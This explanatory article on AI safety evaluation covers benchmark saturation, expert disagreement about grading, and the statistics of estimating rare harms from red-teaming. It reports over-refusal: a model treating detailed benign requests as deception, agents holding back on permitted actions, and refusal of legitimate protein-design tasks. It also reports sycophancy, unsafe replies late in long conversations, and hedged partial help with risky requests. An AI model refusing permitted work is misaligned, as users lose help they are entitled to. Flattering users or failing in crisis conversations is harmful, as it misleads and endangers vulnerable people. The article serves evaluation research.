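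The word "Production" in the name can wrongly suggest an ordinary sample of users' conversations. OpenAI first described the conversations as "representative of production data", but its card for GPT-5.1 more precisely called them representative of challenging examples from that data. GPT-4o's score of 73.5% therefore does not mean that it answered about a quarter of ChatGPT users' questions about self-harm unsafely.

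On the new set, GPT-5's default chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the exploitation failures to be of low severity. It did significantly better on both violent and non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI credits this improvement to a new training method, which aims to have the model give a safe answer rather than choose between helping fully and refusing.

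Scores from different cards are hard to compare. OpenAI reported a score of 79.5% for o4-mini on threatening hate speech in its August 5 card and 72.4% in its August 7 card. The test, the grader or the model could have changed, or the score could vary that much between runs.

### Sycophancy in tests and in use

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5 in two ways. One was an offline test using messages that resembled those from real users and could provoke a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. GPT-5's default chat model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and its reasoning model scored 0.040.

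OpenAI then gave the chat model to some users in early A/B tests and graded a random sample of its responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline test had predicted an improvement of about this size.

This evidence of predictive validity is encouraging but limited, and it compares only two models. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward, using conversations representative of production data. If similar graders produced the reward and both measurements, all three would miss the same kinds of sycophancy. OpenAI published only the relative fall in sycophancy during actual use, so readers cannot tell how often either model flattered people.

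### The October 2025 results

OpenAI made a more ambitious comparison when it updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, to improve its handling of mental health. It reported results from challenge sets, production traffic and clinicians. Comparing them requires converting the challenge-set scores into reductions in the failure rate. On psychosis and mania, for instance, compliance with OpenAI's desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

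| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on the challenge set | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in challenge-set failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in production traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

All three methods found an improvement in every subject, so a fault in one grader is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The sizes of the improvements are harder to interpret.

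The large falls on the challenge sets are partly due to how OpenAI chose the cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. If two models are equally good overall but fail on different conversations, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second look much better. OpenAI ran the August model again on the two new sets, for mental health and emotional reliance, so its low scores there are not just the result of unlucky replies in the past, but the choice of conversations is still biased.

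OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The model may have improved more on the problems the guides describe than on those they omit. Testing on conversations held back from training would not reveal this if graders used the same guides.

The estimates from production traffic may understate the improvement, because the monitoring software can raise false alarms. Suppose it flagged 100 responses before the update, and 27 were false alarms. If real failures then fell by 89%, from 73 to 8, and false alarms stayed at 27, the software would flag 35 responses after the update. The measured fall would be 65%, the figure OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. False alarms could therefore account for the whole gap, though this example doesn't show that they do. Alternatively, the update may have fixed the failures in the challenge set better than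 others that occur in use.

Challenge sets sometimes show a smaller improvement than production data. On suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 61% on the challenge set and by an estimated 65% in production. OpenAI had also added safeguards to the product, so the production figure does not isolate the model's contribution. In two other tests on the subject, reported in the addendum, failures fell by 47% in conversations about intent to self-harm and by 44% in requests for instructions. The size of the measured improvement therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

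The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the challenge sets and production estimates compared it with the GPT-5 of August 15. The older baseline should have made the improvement look bigger, but the clinicians found less improvement. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure and the later 65% measured the same thing, the October model would have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, whereas the clinicians found 39% fewer for psychosis and mania.

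The figures for suicide and self-harm are closer together. GPT-4o's August scores on the Production Benchmarks and the new model's October scores imply that failures fell by 56% for intent and 58% for instructions. The clinicians found a fall of 52%. The agreement is decent, but o4-mini's shifting score is a reason to be wary of combining cards.

Clinicians may have applied broader standards than the automated graders, or reviewed harder cases. They also disagreed with each other on roughly a quarter of the responses, which tends to obscure the difference between two models. OpenAI did not publish the clinicians' failure rates for either model, so a 39% fall could leave few undesired responses or many.

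### Other replacements for saturated tests

OpenAI has since added tests for failures that develop gradually. In August 2025 it had admitted that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer after many messages. By October it had a set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in these conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used simulated users that pursue a conversation adversarially, and it checked every reply, whereas its standard tests grade only the last one. OpenAI says the simulated users allowed further progress where earlier tests had saturated.

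Warning signs can also appear across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry these signs from one conversation to the next. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, "safe-response performance" improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, related updates raised it by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the 50% figure means that safe responses became 1.5 times as common, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate cannot exceed 100%.

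Anthropic first tried to make its single-message tests harder by rewriting the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of the harmful requests in the original tests, which Anthropic kept to catch regressions. The original had 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the new version, Anthropic generated 140,000, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts in each of 14 policy areas. It made the harmful intent less explicit and surrounded the benign questions with long justifications.

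The harmful prompts were barely harder. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% on them, and the older Opus 4.5 scored 99.28%. There were so many prompts that this 0.1-point gap was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety.

The new benign prompts did expose a weakness in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.09% of the benign prompts in the original test. It tended to treat a detailed explanation as a sign of deception. In one example, a supposed medical student described a hospital placement at length and then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined to give diagnostic criteria, while Opus 4.6 answered. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the new benign prompts, so this test was also saturated for the newest model.

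Models have scored lower in tests with longer conversations than in tests with single messages. For these longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a perfect score on single harmful requests about child safety but appropriate behaviour in only 86% of longer conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on single messages about suicide and self-harm and 60% on longer conversations. Its score on longer conversations rose to 94% with the system prompt used on Claude's website.

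These longer tests are not saturated, but they are too small to rank similar models. Fable 5.1 scored 60% with a margin of error of 14 points, about the margin that 50 independent conversations would give. The previous model, Mythos 5, scored 54% with the same margin, so the test cannot show which is better. The simulated users are also based on what experts expect to go wrong, so the tests may miss failures that nobody has anticipated.

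In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced one of its longer tests with one on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and includes ordinary-looking tasks such as debugging code or sorting posts for such a campaign. Partial help now counts as a failure.

Strict grading can lower scores on simple tests too. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on single harmful requests without a system prompt, and Anthropic says it grades these conservatively to see a wider variety of possible failures. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make the injection safer. Many of the replies graded as failures discouraged drug use. Strict grading can uncover subtle problems, but the failure rate may then include replies that some experts would consider helpful.

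Google updates its tests but doesn't publish enough to show whether they are saturated. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives changes from the previous model, such as −3.9% for text safety, rather than either model's score. Google says it revises its questions for balance and quality and refines its graders to reduce errors. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind warns that its latest results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Its staff reviewed the apparent declines by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

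## Scoring cases on which experts disagree

Anyone who builds a test from observed failures has to decide which replies count as failures, and experts often disagree. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies they reviewed. A rater may have misread a conversation, but many disagreements arise because the case is ambiguous.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Sometimes the user's intent is unclear. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. Such a request could come from a display technician, a physics student or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full but refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

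In other cases, the right answer depends on facts about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. Advice to eat a little less and weigh yourself once or twice a week would suit many adults, but it could cause a relapse in a 17-year-old girl who has just regained weight after anorexia. The question doesn't show which of them is asking.

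Experts can also disagree because they apply different standards to the same information. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies about mental health from four models. The psychiatrists rated, among other qualities, how clearly each reply explained the limits of an AI. The strictest gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies that the most lenient psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5, the strictest rated 96% as 2.

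These cases need different remedies. Knowing the user's medical history would settle the question about weight loss, and knowing the user's purpose might settle the one about fireworks. No further information would settle whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is an AI.

### What happens when a benchmark drops disputed cases

Li and colleagues report that benchmark developers often exclude borderline cases on which agreement between raters falls below a set minimum. They cite the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues as finding that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. But that figure also covers uncertainty about graders, unstable models and the choice of test items, so it does not show how many benchmarks drop disputed items.

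Dropping cases on which experts disagree can make a test look saturated. Suppose a test has 800 cases on which experts agree and 200 on which they are split, and an answer passes if it matches the majority opinion. A model that passes all of the 800 but only half of the 200 would score 90% on the full test and 100% if the split cases were dropped.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 800 clear cases | 792 | 792 |
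| Passes on 200 disputed cases | 140 | 100 |
| Score on all 1,000 cases | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| Score without the disputed cases | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Without the disputed cases, both models score 99%, so the test no longer shows a difference between them. Removing these cases also excludes 60 of model A's 68 failures, even though users will keep sending ambiguous messages.

Clear-cut items sometimes saturate first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* excluded the low-ambiguity version of MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, because it was saturated. For the same reason, it excluded the questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, that can be answered from the text provided. It kept the rest of both benchmarks.

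Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue in *PluriHarms* that safety datasets contain too many prompts that are obviously harmless or harmful and too few ambiguous ones, where they think systems are most likely to fail. They had a model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They then selected 150 versions, mostly from the middle of the range, and had the same 100 people rate how harmful each one was. The raters disagreed more about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harm than about the rest. These ratings do not show that disputed prompts lead to more harm in actual use.

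Scoring disputed cases separately would keep them visible without making sudden declines harder to detect in the main score. If a label is little better than a coin toss, many good replies will be scored as failures, and a test for sudden declines works best with clear answers. But if OpenAI had dropped every reply on which a pair of its clinicians disagreed, it would have lost 23% to 29% of them.

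### The ceiling that disagreement sets

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of verdicts about whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each approve half of all replies would agree half the time even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. OpenAI's figures would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians approved half of all replies, and 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%.

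The agreement rate also limits how well any model can score when one expert does the grading. Let p be the probability that an expert gives the correct verdict. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, so p is 0.824 when A is 0.71 and 0.867 when A is 0.77. Even if a model gave a desirable reply every time, a single expert would approve only about 82% to 87% of its replies.

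The calculation assumes that every reply has a correct verdict, that the two experts make mistakes independently and equally often, and that they are as likely to misjudge a good reply as a bad one. It also assumes that all cases are equally hard. If the experts were always right about easy cases and guessed on hard ones, the ceiling would fall to the agreement rate, 71% to 77%. If only one expert made mistakes, a flawless model would score 71% to 77% when graded by that expert and 100% when graded by the other.

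It is doubtful that experts' errors are independent in mental health. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues trained together for 90 minutes and had detailed descriptions of each point on the scales. Their reliability on the eight qualities they rated still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation across all the ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

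The disagreements followed a pattern. In interviews, the most lenient psychiatrist put avoiding direct harm first. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and not try again. The strictest was concerned that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another, and gave 332 of the 360 replies 2 out of 5 on stating the limits of an AI. These standards are so far apart that a reply can be flawless by one and fail by another, so there is no single ceiling. The study had only three raters and used invented, single-message prompts, so it cannot show how common each standard is among psychiatrists.

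Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had a reliability of 0.76 when they placed replies on a staged scale of how far the model had recognised the problem, but only 0.49 when they rated the model's interpretation. Test designers can therefore raise agreement by choosing questions that raters answer more consistently, provided those questions still capture the danger.

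### What an automated score of 92% measures

OpenAI's automated grader gave the October 2025 model scores of 91% to 97%, including 92% for psychosis and mania. These scores exceed the ceiling of 82% to 87%, which would be impossible if the grader stood in for a single clinician and the assumptions held. But the grader checks replies against OpenAI's written guides, so a score of 92% means that the grading model judged 92% of replies to follow those guides, not that a clinician would approve 92% of them.

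OpenAI did not publish how often the grader in these tests agrees with clinicians on the same replies, but other researchers have published such comparisons for other tests. For a suicide-risk test called VERA-MH, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.81 between a GPT-4o grader and the clinicians' consensus. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three grading models with a human consensus on replies to people with signs of psychosis. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across the models and fell as low as 0.34 on individual criteria.

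A developer who uses one automated grader will not see the disagreement that a second might reveal. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) used 880 language-model raters to screen people for depression from the same interviews. Two raters picked at random gave opposite verdicts 44% of the time. Selecting the 75 most accurate raters reduced this to 12%, but even they were split on more than half of the participants.

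### When the grader knows the user

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a safety rating depends on what the grader knows about the user. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money and had a model turn them into questions anyone might ask, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. They kept six questions on each of eight themes. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

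Three models answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for the person in each profile. The table gives the average ratings.

| Subject and model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
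| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The answers were the same in every column, and only the grader's knowledge changed. The rating fell by about two points for highly vulnerable users, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", and rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. A rating for a generic user therefore greatly overstated safety for the first group and slightly understated it for the second.

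The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. The instructions allowed o3 to rate an answer one point lower than the scoring rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had strong resources, which may account for part of the drop. The researchers also did not check the ratings against experts, who might have disagreed with some of them. In one case, a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested keeping it in a savings account while he decided, and then paying off expensive debt. The researchers consider the first step harmful because his debt would accrue more interest than his savings would earn.

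A second experiment tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely users said they would be to mention them, in a survey of 100 users per theme.

For highly vulnerable users, adding five relevant facts reduced the difference between the two ratings from 1.7–2.2 points to 0.7–1.4. The safety rating for these users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The researchers found no significant difference between the two ways of choosing facts, because the professionals' top five and the users' top five shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

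The reported gaps seem to count differences in either direction, since some are much larger than the difference between the average ratings. In finance, the gap that remained for highly vulnerable users was about as large as the gap for users with low vulnerability, whose answers o3 had rated as safer when given the profile. Some of the remaining gap may be ordinary variation between two gradings. On the other hand, real users may disclose less than they say they would, and participants in the medical trial described earlier often left out necessary information.

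A benchmark can also give a model credit for asking for missing information. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 cases and decided whether each contained enough information for a diagnosis. The benchmark uses their decisions to score a model's choice to diagnose, ask a question or abstain. The psychiatrists agreed in 90.4% of cases, so experts can agree on whether information is missing even in a field where they often disagree about the right reply.

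Models had plenty of room to improve at this in 2025. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that lack necessary details, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model abstained on 53% of the questions it should not have answered, and o3 on 44%. In the weight-loss example, a model that first asked about any history of eating disorders could have helped both the healthy adult and the girl recovering from anorexia.

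### Over-refusal and partial answers

Unclear intent can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known tests of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts that contain words or phrases typical of unsafe ones. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more safe requests.

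Both tests were still in use in September 2026, when *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* included them in its comparison. It excluded the over-refusal part of another benchmark, WildGuard, as saturated. Anthropic's harder benign prompts were also saturated for Claude Opus 4.6.

Models still over-refuse in specialised work. RefusalBench contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. In May 2026, refusal rates for 19 models on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when to go ahead with an action. It found that they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

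The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of judgement, because a model can reach a middling rate by refusing at random. Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which is high when a model refuses risky requests but answers benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest requests. A test that records only "refused" or "complied" would miss this. The researchers assigned risk levels from official lists of organisms and toxins. Experts might dispute whether a model should refuse even the riskiest requests, since the prompts describe legitimate research.

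Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI made partial answers a goal of training. Its earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The newer method, safe-completions, bases the reward on the model's reply instead. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because h is low. A general explanation with safer alternatives gets a reward of 0.6 if h = 0.6 and s = 1. For the firework request, GPT-5 withheld the electrical figures and pointed the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data.

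Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods using models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model. Outside reviewers judged pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply was safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
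| Reply was the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In automated grading of a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored nine percentage points higher than o3 on safety where the user's intent was unclear. Its unsafe replies were also milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. In that experiment, the method made the model much more helpful and slightly safer, though the model failed slightly more often on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

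Unlike the training reward, the evaluation has no intermediate values for borderline replies. The automated grader had to label each reply safe or unsafe, and the researchers reduced the reviewers' four-point safety scale to the same two categories for the headline result. A score of 90% therefore does not show how many of the safe replies were borderline. *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues the research on partial answers by keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

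### Ways to score a disputed reply

Suppose five clinicians review a reply to someone who hints at suicide. Three family doctors approve it, but two crisis specialists think it could contribute to a death because it contains no direct question about suicidal thoughts. Whether the reply passes depends on the scoring method.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass | Discards the specialists' objection |
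| Soft label | 0.6 | Does not show who objected |
| Rubric | 5 of 8 points | Someone has to choose the criteria and points |
| Separate scores by group | 100% from family doctors, 0% from specialists | Needs enough raters in each group |
| Severity weight | Large penalty | Experts may disagree about severity too |

A majority vote works well against random mistakes. Under the assumptions of the ceiling calculation, a panel of three would approve 92% to 95% of a flawless model's replies, compared with 82% to 87% for one expert. But when experts apply different standards, the result only reflects the standard with more supporters on the panel. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, notes that accuracy and similar measures assume a single correct label.

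*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) defines a soft label as the share of raters who chose a verdict. If three of five clinicians approve a reply, its soft label for approval is 0.6, and a grader tested against that label should predict about 0.6 rather than a confident pass. Averaging soft labels across replies can hide how much the clinicians disagree. If three of five clinicians approve every reply from one model, and all five approve 60% of another model's replies and reject the rest, both models average 0.6. The second model's failures are much clearer because all five clinicians agree on them, so a report should include the spread of soft labels as well as the average.

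A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller questions. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians write criteria for each conversation and give them positive or negative points. In the example, a reply might earn three points for suggesting someone to contact and two for warmth, but miss three because it didn't ask directly about suicide. Raters will probably agree on whether the reply asked about suicide. They may still disagree on whether asking should be worth three points or be required, but the rubric makes that choice visible.

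Vague criteria lack this advantage. The three psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of potential harm separately, but the two sets of scores were highly correlated (0.91). The psychiatrists seem to have relied on a general impression of risk.

Separate scores for each group show whose standards a model meets. Yu and colleagues regard systematic disagreement between demographic groups as "signal, not noise". In *PluriHarms*, people with more experience of abuse online rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. Raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for the content of the prompts, so scores by demographic group will not capture most disagreements. Predictions of individual ratings were more accurate when they accounted for the particular rater.

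*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that software for predicting individual ratings made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with the others, so simulated opinions are a poor substitute for recruiting people with minority views. Raters who contribute many labels can also dominate an overall score. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) avoids this by calculating a score for each rater and then averaging the scores.

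Severity weights make a serious objection count even when most clinicians don't share it. If a potentially fatal failure has a weight of 10 and a trivial one a weight of 1, the disputed reply gets a penalty of 4, which is two-fifths of 10, because two of the five clinicians object. A trivial failure that all five recognise gets a penalty of 1. But the weights can also make a score unstable. In the VERA-MH study, the most common split between clinicians was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which accounted for 27.5% of 229 disagreements. In such cases, the choice of clinician could move a reply from no penalty to the maximum.

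The public may not be a good source of weights for chatbot harms either. The raters in PluriHarms gave more weight to immediate physical danger than to psychological harm, which a long conversation with a chatbot may cause.

For a release decision, a developer could use specific criteria to score most replies and order a further review of any reply that even one qualified clinician considers potentially fatal. This would produce more false alarms than a majority vote, but losing such a warning in an average would be hard to justify.

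### Error to remove or information to keep

The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed were divided over what disagreement means. One considered reliable labels necessary but not sufficient for a valid test. He had found serious inconsistencies even in well-known image benchmarks, where anyone can check the right answer. Another, who worked on mental health, held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. He found this extremely hard to organise, and said psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm even within their own field.

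A third developer saw disagreement as part of what a benchmark should measure, and her ideal test would cover the whole range of views. She pointed out that people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, so a benchmark that requires agreement will leave some out. The method described in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) also accounts for disagreement, by comparing a system's output with each rater's own stable opinion instead of a combined label. It drastically lowered the reported performance on some tasks.

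Both views can be right about different cases. If a rater overlooked a sentence in which the user mentioned pills, a discussion should correct the mistake, and keeping the original label would only add noise. If two psychiatrists have read everything and can each state the rule they applied, more training may only teach one of them to use the other's rule. Test designers can tell these cases apart by recording ratings before and after a discussion, along with the reasons for any change.

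Developers still have to choose a standard, because a model can give only one reply. If they publish the individual ratings, clinicians who hold a different standard can recalculate the score.

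## How to estimate how often a rare harm will occur

Even when experts agree on which replies are failures, a developer still has to find out how often they happen. Very rare failures matter when a chatbot handles many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 3,000 prompts would almost always miss it.

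### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model replies to 520 harmful prompts, the number in the AdvBench safety benchmark, and the grader finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^520. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.5%, so the result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so the result does little to rule out that rate.

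The usual way to set a limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 520 prompts produce no failures, it gives an upper limit of 0.58% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts, and the result is compatible with any rate below that.

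The same formula shows how large a test has to be. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If there were one failure, the developer would need about 474,000 trials. The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the limit for 520 prompts rises from 0.58% to 0.72%.

### The evidential ceiling

A developer may also want to know how strongly a clean result favours one claim over another, for example that a new model is half as dangerous as it might have been. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of a clean result from a risky model, with harm rate p₁, by the probability of a clean result from an acceptable model, with harm rate p₀:

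Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a Λ of about 0.07 and cuts the odds roughly 14-fold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives a Λ of 0.77, and someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being risky should lower that to 44%.

Kaur defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the most that any single outcome could shift those odds, given how many prompts the tester can run. A clean result is the strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can produce, so Λ sets the ceiling for evidence of safety, and rescoring the same replies later cannot raise it.

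The table gives Kaur's figures, in bits, for 520 prompts. One bit doubles or halves the odds. The acceptable model's harm rate is always half the risky model's.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Clean result | One harmful output | What one harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.779 | 2.772 | Acceptable model |
| 1 in 200 | 1.882 | 0.879 | Acceptable model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Risky model |
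| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.963 | Risky model |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | Risky model |

In a test of n outputs, finding no harmful outputs is as strong evidence for the acceptable rate as finding exactly one is for the risky rate when the risky rate equals ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), where r is the acceptable rate divided by the risky rate. With r = 0.5 and n = 520, this is 1.33 in 1,000. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output if the risky rate is higher than this, and weaker if it is lower.

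Kaur uses the crossing rate to answer critics who dismiss safety benchmarks, but it slightly overstates the value of clean results. At a harm rate of 1%, a risky model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also a good sign. A single harmful output suggests risk only when the risky model's rate is below about 2.67 in 1,000. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful output that suggests risk only when that rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

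Kaur's broader conclusion does not depend on that comparison. Developers can use benchmarks of ordinary size to certify that a common harm is under control. If the risky rate is 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is risky, and 458 cut them tenfold. If the risky rate is 1 in 100,000, the same reductions take 138,629 and 460,514 prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. On that assumption, a clean benchmark cannot even halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, so developers need some other kind of evidence.

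The figure of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and automated testing may raise it. Anthropic's expanded single-message test is already larger, but it has only 5,000 harmful requests in each policy area, so a model that passed every test in one area could still have a failure rate of 0.06% there.

How far the odds need to fall depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it would be L times worse, and the odds that the model is risky start at O, Kaur's rule is to release only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 would need 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

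Skilled red-teaming can supply the same evidence with far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of experts has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from a risky model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If the team fails, that provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure provides only about 0.6 bits. A high attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone has also tried the attacks on models known to be acceptable. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, they count as a single trial.

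### Prompts that resemble each other but not real use

All these calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. But benchmark designers often write many variations on one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports.

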